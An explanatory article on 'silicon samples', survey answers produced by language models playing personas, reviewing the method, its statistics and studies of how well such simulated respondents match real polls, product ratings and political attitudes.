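# Can language models simulate human personas? Silicon samples, stereotypes and brittle answers

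## How a language model is made to answer as a survey respondent

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that a language model produces while playing many different people. A researcher writes a short description of a person (the persona), instructs the model to answer a survey question as that person would, and repeats this with hundreds or thousands of other personas. The researcher then tabulates the answers as percentages, as with real respondents. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) named the method, and companies now sell versions of it under labels such as "synthetic respondents".

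### What a survey estimates, and why people want a substitute

A sample survey estimates what a population thinks by asking a small part of it. If 54 percent of respondents approve of the president, the pollster reports 54 percent as the estimate for all adults. The figure for the whole sample is called the topline, and the figure for one group, such as Republicans or people over 65, is called a subgroup estimate.

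Generalising from a sample to a population is safest when participants are chosen at random. Pew Research Center, a large American pollster, explains in its *Q&A* on threats to polling that it picks addresses at random from a list of all US home addresses and sends letters to them, and that nobody can volunteer. Many cheaper polls are "opt-in", meaning anyone can sign up, including people who rush through the questions to collect the reward.

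Random selection also lets pollsters calculate the likely error. If a share p of the population holds some view, about 95 percent of simple random samples of n people will give an estimate within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. With p = 0.5 and n = 3,488, this margin is 1.7 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives 1.8 points for a June 2026 survey of that size; weighting some respondents more heavily than others usually reduces precision slightly. The margin is much larger for small groups. A group that makes up 3 percent of the population supplies about 30 people to a sample of 1,000, and the margin for those 30 is about 18 points. A pollster who wants a usable figure for the group has to recruit and pay many more of its members.

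People have become hard to recruit for surveys in general. In that June survey, 86 percent of the invited panel members responded, but the rate drops to 3 percent after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since left it. Getting a higher rate takes time and several ways to respond. SSRS's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey (NPORS)* page describes a study that ran from January to June, let people answer online, on paper or by phone, and had a 30 percent response rate.

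A low response rate does not by itself make a survey wrong. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* distinguishes the loss of precision that comes from having fewer answers from bias, which is worse but arises only when nonrespondents differ from respondents on what the survey measures. Young people, for example, are more often unemployed and less likely to respond, so an uncorrected survey understates unemployment. Statisticians correct for this by weighting, in this case by counting each young respondent as somewhat more than one person. Brookings reports that studies of federal economic surveys have mostly found little bias, although since 2020 one major survey has needed new weights because nonresponse had become linked to income.

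The more obvious motive is to save money. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, an article by a machine learning researcher. A silicon sample of the same size costs a tiny fraction of that and is ready the same day.

Academics, market researchers and political campaigns all use the method in 2026. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether silicon samples can mimic respondents in polling before the US midterm elections. QUT, a university in Brisbane, notes growing discussion of the idea in polling, market research and public consultation. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the polling company YouGov bought a synthetic-response firm in 2024 and that another pollster, Savanta, now offers clients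 virtual focus groups. It also describes a British company building synthetic voters to advise canvassers in a mayoral election on what to talk about on each street. The practice reached a wider public in March 2026, when the news site Axios published a figure on trust in doctors and nurses without at first disclosing that it came from a simulation by the start-up Aaru. Pew has experimented with silicon samples but does not use them for its reporting.

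### Why a persona changes the output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text so far. The probability of token n given all the tokens before it is written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" has a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" has a low one, while the reverse is true after "Can you eat". To write a longer text, the software picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives nearly the same output on every run.

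A persona is extra text placed before the question, and it affects the answer in the same way as "come" and "eat" do. Describing the speaker as a strong Republican from a small town makes some answers more probable and others less, because such descriptions tend to go with certain opinions in the model's training text. This can happen without a record of any particular Republican. But the answers will match those of real Republicans only if the associations in the training text resemble the ones among real people, which has to be tested and can vary by topic.

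How a researcher phrases the persona depends on the type of model. A base model is trained only to continue text. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They wrote a backstory in the first person ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and ended it where the answer should come, so that the most likely continuation was an answer. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow instructions and produce responses that human raters like. Chat assistants and the models in most recent silicon samples are of this type, and a researcher can simply tell them to "answer as this person".

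Raters reward good answers, and nothing in that process rewards the model for giving less common answers as often as real people do. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that one output from such a model is therefore not a random draw from the answers that people with the persona's profile would give, although silicon sampling treats it as one.

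### From profiles to percentages

A researcher first chooses the profiles, or backstories, that the model will answer as. Without them, the model's estimate of public opinion would reflect whoever wrote its training text. Suppose people under 40 wrote 60 percent of that text but make up 30 percent of voters, and 70 percent of them support some policy, compared with 40 percent of older people. The mix in the text gives 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 percent support, while the electorate's mix gives 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49 percent. Argyle and colleagues proposed taking the mix from a representative survey of real people. They express the share giving a certain answer V as the sum of P(V | B) × P(B) over all backstories B. The survey supplies P(B), the frequency of each backstory, and the model supplies only P(V | B), the chance of the answer given the backstory. Changing the choice of backstories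 cannot correct errors in the model's P(V | B).

The profiles can come from several places. Argyle and colleagues made one silicon respondent for each real participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. This works only if someone has already interviewed those people. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, needed only the share of a group that had each attribute. They drew race, gender, age, party and four other attributes at random, each from its own distribution. Separate draws ignore how attributes go together. In a population that is half conservative Republicans and half liberal Democrats, they would produce a liberal Republican or a conservative Democrat half the time, though the population contains neither.

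Census records keep real combinations of traits but lack political attitudes. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) therefore took 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised US census data and added estimates of each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits. The estimates came from regression models fitted on some 15,000 earlier interviews. The three researchers work with Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in whether AI can replace them.

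Next comes the wording. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona lists 31 attributes: the country, nine facts about the person's life, and 21 personal values with the person's own rating of each. A prompt in the same style, shortened and with an invented respondent, could look like this:

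```
Answer as a survey respondent who fits this description.

Country: Portugal
Age: 63
Gender: Male
Type of area: Village
Years in education: 9
Current situation: Retired
Household size: 2
Managing on household income: With difficulty
Health: Fair

How well each of these fits you (from "very well" to "not at all"):
Keeping up family customs: Very well
Taking risks: Not at all
Protecting the countryside: Fairly well
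Earning a lot of money: Slightly

Question: Should your town spend more on buses, even if
local taxes go up?

Pick one answer:
- Definitely
- Probably
- Probably not
- Definitely not

Reply with the answer you picked and nothing else.
```

Suchecki and Florès copied all the attribute values from the survey file and did not let a model rewrite them. A model's description might make a person seem more consistent than they are, which alone would make the answers look more predictable. But copied values can be misleading. One attribute records whether the person has ever had children living at home, and only respondents with no children at home now get that question. For about a third of the personas, the prompt therefore reads "Not applicable" without explaining that this means children live in the household.

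The researcher then decides how many questions to ask at once. Suchecki and Florès sent one persona and one question per call and kept no history, so that no answer could influence a later one. Putting the whole questionnaire into a single call is much faster. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports about 3 seconds per synthetic respondent, against 20 seconds with repeated calls. For 60,360 synthetic respondents, that is 50 hours of running time instead of 335. But in a single call, the model's earlier answers become part of the text that conditions its later ones.

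Researchers can get an answer from the model in several ways, and the choice matters. The simplest is to have the model return one option and let a program match it to the survey's answer codes. Researchers can also skip the written answer and look up the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, as *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) does, if the model's supplier makes them available. A third way, which Morris and colleagues used, is to ask the model to write out a distribution. For example, it might give a persona a 65 percent chance of approving of Donald Trump's presidency, a 30 percent chance of disapproving and a 5 percent chance of not knowing.

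If a model correctly gives each of 100 personas a 60 percent probability of answering "yes", averaging those probabilities gives 60 percent "yes". Randomly drawing one answer per persona from those probabilities gives about the same result, but taking each persona's most probable answer gives 100 percent. The prompt in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks for the respondent's most likely answer, and a model that followed this literally would make every such majority unanimous. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tests this design choice by comparing counts of single selections with averages of stated distributions.

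The last step is to combine the answers. If each persona gives a single answer, the estimate for an option is the share of personas that chose it. If the model instead gives a probability for each option, the estimate is the average of those probabilities across personas. When the mix of personas does not match the population, the researcher weights them as a pollster weights respondents. Morris and colleagues used raking, which adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time and repeats until the weighted sample matches the census on all of them. Suchecki and Florès did not weight their main analysis because they were comparing each synthetic answer with one real person's answer, not estimating European opinion. A researcher can also calculate a margin of error for the final percentages, but it covers only random variation in which personas and answers were drawn, not errors in the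 model's own probabilities.

### Kinds of persona

Personas differ in what they contain. A demographic persona gives traits such as age, sex, race, education, income and region. An attitudinal persona adds the person's party, ideology, or values such as tradition and equality. Suchecki and Florès's prompt mixes the two types, and two thirds of the items it lists are values. Some attitudinal personas consist only of a person's answers to other survey questions.

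A life-story persona replaces the list with a narrative, either invented or taken from an interview. *AI use needs a cautionary pause*, a commentary from Singapore's IPS Commons, describes how Stanford University researchers interviewed more than 1,000 people in depth and simulated each person from their interview.

The Stanford personas also count as digital twins because they were meant to reproduce particular people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) defines digital twins as models of real individuals. They are usually built from an interview or a long record of one person's survey answers. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports an experiment for which Pew also built digital twins. Companies use the term loosely. Morris and colleagues apply it to their census-based personas, although the census data did not include those people's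 political views, which the team had to predict.

Claudio Novelli, a Yale University researcher interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), places these methods on a range. At the flimsy end is asking a chatbot to make up a voter. At the other end is the digital twin, which he considers the most accurate option but also the most demanding legally and computationally. He recommends that political parties use the middle option, a synthetic population that matches the real one statistically without copying any particular person.

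### The conditional mean

Even a long persona leaves out most of a person, and people who share a profile still disagree. For example, ten retired women from Polish villages who match on every listed attribute might rate their worry about climate change, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), as 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Their average, 3.2, is the conditional mean, which is the average answer of all real people with a given profile. It is written E[Y | X = x], where Y is the answer and x the profile. Hardly any people match on all 31 attributes, so researchers have to estimate the conditional mean, for instance with a regression over the whole sample.

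Each woman's answer then has two parts. If she answered 5, her profile accounts for 3.2, and the remaining 1.8 includes the effects of her experiences, her neighbours and whatever she heard on the radio that morning. It also includes some noise, since people do not always give the same answer twice.

A model could use the profile in two ways. It could answer like one of the ten women picked at random, giving a 2 on one run and a 5 on another. Or it could give the profile's typical answer, a 3, every time, which is roughly what Suchecki and Florès believe happens. Ten answers of 3 average 3.0, close enough to the true 3.2 that a topline would hardly show the difference, but none of them represents the women who answered 1 or 5.

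## What it would mean for a model to simulate respondents

Whether ten identical answers simulate the ten Polish women well depends on what a researcher wants to know about them. Saying a model "simulates people" can mean at least five things, and a model can do well on some while failing badly on others.

### Five claims that come apart

The most modest claim is that the topline, or overall result, is right. A researcher may also claim that the subgroup estimates are right, so that synthetic Republicans or pensioners answer as the real ones do as a group. A third claim is that the model reproduces the relations between variables. Social scientists often care less about how many people support a tax than about how strongly support depends on income, after allowing for party. A fourth is that people with the same profile disagree with each other as much in the silicon sample as in life. Finally,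 a researcher may claim that each persona gives the same answer as the particular person it is based on.

Suppose a town has 100 homeowners and 100 renters, and 70 of the homeowners and 40 of the renters want a new bypass. A model is given only whether each person owns or rents, and returns the more likely answer for that group, so it answers yes for every homeowner and no for every renter. The middle column of figures below shows this model's results. The last column shows the expected results for a model that draws each answer at random using the true rates for each group.

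| | Real people | Likelier answer for everyone | Random draws at the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, whole town | 55% | 50% | 55% |
| Yes, homeowners | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Yes, renters | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Gap between the groups | 30 points | 100 points | 30 points |
| Correlation between housing and answer | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Chance that two homeowners disagree | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Individual answers correct | | 65% | 55% |

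A company could advertise the topline in the middle column, which is only 5 points off, but a political scientist analysing the same data would conclude that housing completely determines what people think of the bypass.

The individual answers look respectable too. The model is right about 70 homeowners and 60 renters, or 65 percent of everyone. However, guessing "yes" for all 200 people would be right 55 percent of the time without any model. Proportionate reduction in error (PRE) measures the improvement over that guess:

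PRE = (E₀ − E₁) / E₀

E₀ is the number of errors made by guessing the most common answer for everyone, and E₁ is the number the model makes. Here the guess makes 45 errors per 100 people and the model makes 35, so PRE is (45 − 35) / 45, or about 0.22. A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the guess scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

No method that uses housing alone could score above 0.22 in this town, because the best guess for each person is the likelier answer in their group. A low score can therefore mean that people are hard to predict, not that the model is poor. The random draws get every group figure right, but they match only 58 percent of homeowners (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) and 52 percent of renters, which gives an even lower PRE of 0. A buyer who compared the two models on individual accuracy would choose the one that gives everyone in a group the same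 answer.

A correct overall figure is also weak evidence that the model has the groups right. A model that put support at 55 percent among both homeowners and renters would match the town's overall level of support but miss the difference between the two groups.

Real tests also show that a model can come close on the overall result and still misjudge subgroups and individuals. The survey company Verasight scored its first silicon sample separately at each of these three levels. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, with personas based on 1,500 real respondents. Morris and colleagues, who ran the test, report that the estimate of Donald Trump's approval was about 4 points off, while estimates of opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents were off by roughly 15 points on average. The model also misclassified about 20 percent of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of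 him. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large US election survey and also found weak subgroup estimates, although advocates often cite subgroup estimates as a strength of the method.

### Algorithmic fidelity and the GPT-3 studies

The optimistic case began with Argyle and colleagues in 2022. Researchers already knew that language models absorb racial, gender and other biases from their training text, and most treated this as a single fault of the whole model. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases, both for and against the same groups, and that a suitable backstory brings out the ones a particular group holds. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social contexts in a model mirror those in human groups.

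"Out of One, Many" proposes four criteria for judging whether a model can simulate human respondents. In a "social science Turing test", people should be unable to tell the model's responses from human ones. Under "backward continuity", readers should be able to infer the persona's main traits from the response. Under "forward continuity", the response should follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content. Under "pattern correspondence", the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. The paper sets no pass marks and calls for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

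Only pattern correspondence directly tests the statistics that people want from a survey. A response can sound human, fit its backstory and still be wrong for most people with that profile. Stereotyped responses are especially likely to pass the test of backward continuity, because they make the speaker's group obvious.

In their first study, Argyle and colleagues used an existing survey in which Americans had written four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. GPT-3 wrote the same kind of lists from a backstory for each respondent. The team then paid 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists without knowing who or what had written them. The judges thought that 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of the GPT-3 lists came from humans, a difference well within chance. They correctly identified the writer's party for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent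 of the GPT-3 lists. Random guessing among Democrat, Republican and independent would be right 33 percent of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-3 could write like a partisan, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 could estimate how many people hold a given opinion.

The second study looked at votes in three presidential elections. Each backstory gave the person's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether they discussed politics. The 2012 and 2016 backstories also gave the person's state and feelings about the flag. The researchers recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete "I voted for" with each candidate. For the individual comparison, they counted a probability above 50 percent for the Republican candidate as a Republican vote, the same likelier-answer rule as in the bypass example. The table gives their results, with PRE calculated from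 the other columns.

| Election | Republican share, survey | Republican share, GPT-3 | Individual votes matched | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 85% | 0.63 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 87% | 0.73 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 89% | 0.73 |

These are strong scores for a model released in 2020, but they depend heavily on the party and ideology in the backstory. GPT-3 matched 97 percent of strong partisans in all three years and about three quarters of weak partisans in 2012 and 2016. Among independents who leaned to neither party, it matched 53 percent in 2020, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that such voters are hard for anyone to predict.

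The 2020 election was the only one studied that took place after GPT-3's training text ended, in 2019. Between 2016 and 2020, Trump's share fell by 6.5 points among the survey's respondents and rose by 4 points in the silicon sample. The comparison is imperfect because the 2020 backstories lacked two items, but it suggests that a model can predict most individual votes correctly and still get the direction of change in a candidate's share wrong.

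For the third study, the team gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 survey and had it predict the answer to a twelfth, repeating this for each question. They then measured how strongly each pair of questions was associated, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). In the bypass example, it is 0.30 for the real people and 1 for the model that gives everyone the more likely answer. GPT-3's values differed from the human ones by only 0.026 on average, and pairs with weak associations in the human data mostly had weak associations in GPT-3's. This average can hide errors, because values that are too high cancel values that are too low. Still, the study tested relations between variables directly, which many later evaluations have not done.

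Argyle and colleagues expected GPT-3's answers to match people's only in their overall distribution, and did not claim that the model could simulate a specific individual. They recommended using silicon samples before a human survey, to try out question wordings and find relationships worth testing. The model's part of the first study cost $29. They limited their conclusion to American politics and said that researchers would have to establish fidelity again for each new model and subject.

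### Product rankings and the UK panels

Some of the best results since then come from market research. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated ideas for personal care products. Each person saw one idea and said how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5. The products were hypothetical, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the results. Maier and colleagues work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and for Colgate-Palmolive.

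When the researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a rating from 1 to 5, it nearly always said 3, while most real people had said 4 or 5. So they let it answer in a sentence, such as "I'd probably buy it", and converted the sentence into a probability for each rating using semantic similarity rating. In this method, a second model turns the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for five reference sentences, one for each rating. The more similar the answer is to a reference sentence, the more probability that rating receives. For example, if the similarities to the sentences for 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.55, subtracting the lowest value leaves 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.05. Dividing each by their total, 0.20, gives probabilities of 0, 10, 25, 40 and 25 percent.

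The main result is that the synthetic product rankings reached 90 percent of human test-retest reliability. This figure is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of answers that were right. The real products all had average ratings close to 4, so even a second human survey would have ranked them somewhat differently. To estimate how differently, the researchers repeatedly split each survey's respondents into two halves and correlated the products' average ratings in one half with those in the other. They then divided the correlation between synthetic and human averages by the correlation between the halves. If two human halves correlated at 0.70, for example, a synthetic correlation of 0.63 would score 90 percent.

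The method also produced a realistic spread of ratings. Maier and colleagues measured this as 1 minus the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative percentages, so identical distributions score 1. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88 with the new method.

But the most informative test may be the one without personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, matched the human distribution even better in that test, with a score of 0.91, while its ranking score fell from 92 to 50 percent. Every synthetic respondent to a given survey had the same prompt, so the spread in their answers could not have come from differences between the people described. Part of the spread comes from the method, which divides each answer among several ratings. The rankings are therefore better evidence than the spread that the personas contributed something, and the spread is only weak evidence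 that the model reproduced disagreement between people.

The subgroup results were mixed. Synthetic respondents with money problems were less willing to buy, as real ones were, and GPT-4o also reproduced the lower interest among the youngest and oldest people. The synthetic respondents did not consistently reproduce patterns by gender, region and ethnicity. The team had tuned the reference sentences by hand on these 57 surveys, so the method might work less well on others.

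A British study from July 2026 compared silicon samples with the online panels that companies buy. Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics and New York University and Ben Warner, a co-founder of the synthetic-audience company Electric Twin, put the same questions to Electric Twin's synthetic audience and to 7,755 people from seven sources. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* that the sources were two opt-in panels, the research platform Prolific, two services that combine several panels, and two samples recruited through Facebook and Instagram. The synthetic audience fell within the range of the human samples on most questions. Electric Twin funded the study and both researchers own shares in the company, but they registered their plan in advance.

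Voting intention differed by as much as 20 points between the human sources, so a company that switches from a cheap panel to a silicon sample may not be giving up an accurate figure. The main result, that the synthetic figures fell within the range of the human samples, also means less when that range is wide. Weighting narrowed it by removing more than 80 percent of the differences between the samples. Research Live's *Synthetic surveys comparable to traditional research, finds study* quotes the paper as saying that synthetic data could capture "central tendencies similar to real respondents". That claim concerns toplines and does not cover the spread of opinion or the relations between variables.

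### The 2026 midterms

A model tested on a past election may have been trained on the results. Two teams avoided this problem by simulating voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

Jonaitis and colleagues simulated the vote for the House of Representatives. They gave their personas biographies, memories of major events and, in some cases, recent news. They then led the personas through several steps, based on research into how people arrive at survey answers, before asking whether and how they would vote. A statistical model estimated the vote for each type of voter and weighted each type by its share of the population. The Democrats led by 18.7 points in the simulation, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average at the time. The team used the polls as the benchmark and treated the difference as a sign of persistent leftward bias.

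The Democrats won by 14 points, 56 percent to 42 (Montanaro and Conley, 2026, *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*). Polls from the last three weeks had put their lead at about 9 points (Morris, 2026, *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*). The polls therefore underestimated the lead by about 5 points, and the personas overestimated it by about the same amount. Before the election, the personas had looked much less accurate than the polls. This shows the risk of judging a simulation only against other surveys, though one national result cannot show which method is better.

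Fourteen Senate races allow a somewhat better comparison. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns created 1,000 personas per state and had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, estimate each one's chances of voting for either party. They adjusted the mix of personas to match the 2024 election result and Pew figures on party identification. They froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

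| | GPT-6 personas | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared miss, so it gives extra weight to large misses. Much of the error here comes from a lean shared by all the races. Removing it leaves about 6.0 points of error for the personas (√(8.3² − 5.7²)) and 5.1 for the polls. The polls are still more accurate, but by a smaller margin, and 14 races are too few to tell how the two methods would compare in another year.

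The personas got the direction of most differences between groups right, and their subgroup estimates correlated at 0.79 with those of a large survey of voters. But they understated the differences, and their errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. These people's choices are the hardest to infer from party and past votes. The House personas leaned too far towards the Democrats and the Senate personas too far towards the Republicans, so no standard correction for "AI bias" would have fixed both.

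Verasight's business is surveying real people, so this result helps it commercially, just as the British result helps Electric Twin. But the team froze the forecasts before the election, so it could not adjust them to fit the outcome.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Elections are a favourable case for silicon samples, because party loyalty predicts most votes and models' training data contains a great deal about both. Earlier in 2026, Morris and colleagues tested 16 questions, some much less familiar. They tried to build the strongest pipeline they could, THESEUS, which combined the census-based personas described earlier with GPT-5.4. The model reasoned through each persona's politics, background and news habits before giving probabilities. This reasoning step cut the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points.

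THESEUS came within 2.1 points of human surveys on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on which party people would support for Congress. Repeated polls of 1,000 people would differ from each other by nearly as much. But THESEUS missed by 12.8 points on how much people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, by 11.0 on a federal budget question and by 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC. An earlier experiment with GPT-5.2 had an average error of 14.5 points across 52 questions on subjects such as politics, health care, education and technology.

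Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample reduces random variation but not the model's own errors.

The estimates for party groups were less accurate than the toplines, with average errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. THESEUS pulled each group towards an even split, so its simulated Republicans were not conservative enough and its simulated Democrats were not liberal enough. When the parties are about the same size, these errors largely cancel in the topline.

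In the bypass example, by contrast, the gap between the groups grew. The way the model was asked may explain some of the difference, since taking the more likely answer pushes groups apart, while averaging cautious probabilities brings them together. The personas may also have contributed, because their party and 2024 vote came from separate regression models. Unless something tied those predictions together, the sample would have contained too many Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris, and even a perfect language model would then have made Republicans look too moderate. Morris and colleagues attribute roughly half of the total error to predicting the personas' attitudes and the other half to the language model.

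### Prediction and measurement

Morris and colleagues conclude that silicon samples are predictions of public opinion, not measurements of it. Ben Recht, a computer scientist, explores this distinction in *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), his notes for a seminar on forecasting. For Recht, a measurement must concern something that exists now and that a researcher can quantify, while a forecast concerns a quantity that does not exist yet, such as the number of ballots a candidate will receive. Forecasters do not have to talk to anyone. Some predict elections from economic growth and the president's approval, and nobody objects if the predictions are good.

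Recht writes that "For prediction, LLMs are excellent," and cites new work by Eva Vivalt in which models predicted the results of randomised trials in economics with surprising accuracy. But he is doubtful when researchers treat the models' output as a measurement of what a public thinks.

Polling people provides new information that simulating them does not. *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article in the election forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, describes polling as collecting data and silicon sampling as using a model to predict what a poll would find. Silver gives the example of young Black men who voted for Trump. A model might estimate their views reasonably well from older data, but if those views changed last month, someone would have to ask them to find out. Giving the model recent news can help if the news covers the change, but such coverage usually relies on someone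 else having asked them.

Supporters of silicon samples can reply that polls are partly predictions too. Pollsters weight their respondents and guess which of them will vote, and Recht suspects that some could forecast elections about as well from their adjustments alone. He also doubts that anyone has a satisfactory account of what a poll measures. But adjusting answers that people gave is different from predicting those answers, and the midterms show why the distinction is useful. Morris believes that most high-quality samples were politically representative and that the polls missed mainly because of their assumptions about turnout. If he is right, the polls measured opinion fairly well but failed to predict who would vote.

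Another reply is that, even granting the distinction, a prediction is enough for many purposes. Warner, of Electric Twin, compares polls and synthetic audiences to a hammer and a saw, which do different jobs. He told Silver's newsletter that asking people how they will vote is probably more accurate than predicting it from other data, but that his system could still help a campaign model turnout. Maier and colleagues suggest that companies use synthetic consumers to screen product ideas and save human panels for the most promising. The human panel would then catch a bad idea that the model had rated highly, but nobody would notice a good idea that the model had screened out. A former YouGov researcher quoted in New Statesman (2026) thinks silicon samples could handle a routine market research tracker but might fail on anything novel, since the model would have nothing to compare it with.

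The reply is sound when users know roughly how accurate a prediction will be, but this is harder to know for a silicon sample than for a poll. A random sample of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about 3 points whether the question is about the president or Venezuela. THESEUS's error ranged from about 2 to 13 points, and nothing in its output indicated which questions it had predicted badly. Users can find this out only by comparing earlier predictions with human answers to similar questions. A new event has no such answers, and Morris and colleagues note that retraining a model on survey data about the event would require running the survey first. Silicon samples are therefore easiest to trust on questions that pollsters already ask often, where another estimate is least useful.

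## Personas change a model's answers, but do they make them more accurate?

A useful persona has to move the model's answers towards those of the people it describes. Researchers can check whether personas change the answers by comparing a model's output under different ones, but to check accuracy they also need answers from real people. Suppose 50 percent of pensioners support a tax, and a model without a persona puts their support at 60 percent. If an instruction to answer as a pensioner raises the figure to 80 percent, the persona has a large effect, but the error has grown from 10 points to 30.

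### Personas on the Political Compass

The largest studies of whether personas change answers use the Political Compass Test, a quiz that has been online since 2001. As Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, respondents read 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned", and choose one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers places them on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

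Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, gave the quiz to four small open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered as 200,000 characters from PersonaHub, a collection of short descriptions that language models wrote. The characters include a historian from Ankara who specialises in Turkish journalism and a Sri Lankan athletics coach. A full run produced 12.4 million answers. The characters landed in many places on the compass, but most were in the left-libertarian quarter.

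Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, added three models with at least 70 billion parameters and collected more than 260 million answers. Each small model's characters covered between 14 and 35 percent of the political compass, and each large model's covered between 37 and 49 percent. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, coverage rose from 35 to 49 percent, but the characters' average distance from their centre fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45 points. The extra coverage probably came from a minority of characters at the edges.

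The positions also depended on the subject of the descriptions. Characters connected with business tended to land further to the right on economics, and those connected with history further to the left. The differences came mostly from responses to a few statements on topics such as regulating companies and selling drinking water.

In both studies, the researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description. The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction on both axes. In the 2025 study, it moved the large models about 5 points on the economic axis and 7 on the social axis, while the left-libertarian label moved them only 1 to 2 points on each. One likely reason is that most characters were already in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass.

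The small models responded less predictably to the left-libertarian label. The table shows the average movement on the economic axis in each study. A minus sign means a move to the left, which is the intended direction.

| Model | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 |

All four shifts changed direction between the two studies, although both used the same character collection and quiz. The later study used cleaned-up descriptions, and other details of the procedure may also have differed. Whatever the cause, neither column reliably shows how these models treat a left-libertarian persona.

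Larger models were more consistent. All three moved left and towards the libertarian end when given the left-libertarian label, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, showed a similar pattern in a small trial. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and also found that larger models separated political personas more clearly. However, most of those models did not become more authoritarian when given a persona that was both left-wing and authoritarian.

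### What the quiz can and cannot show

Personas changed the models' answers in these studies, sometimes by a lot. But the studies cannot show whether the answers became more accurate, because the characters are invented. The historian from Ankara, for example, has no real opinions about drinking water to compare with the model's answers. Bernardelle and colleagues likewise describe their results as evidence of how models respond to personas, not as estimates for any real population.

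The quiz is also a poor measure of political opinion. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, point out that its makers have published little about how they developed or tested its statements. Some statements are loaded, and one is about astrology. By contrast, researchers have spent decades using and documenting the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes.

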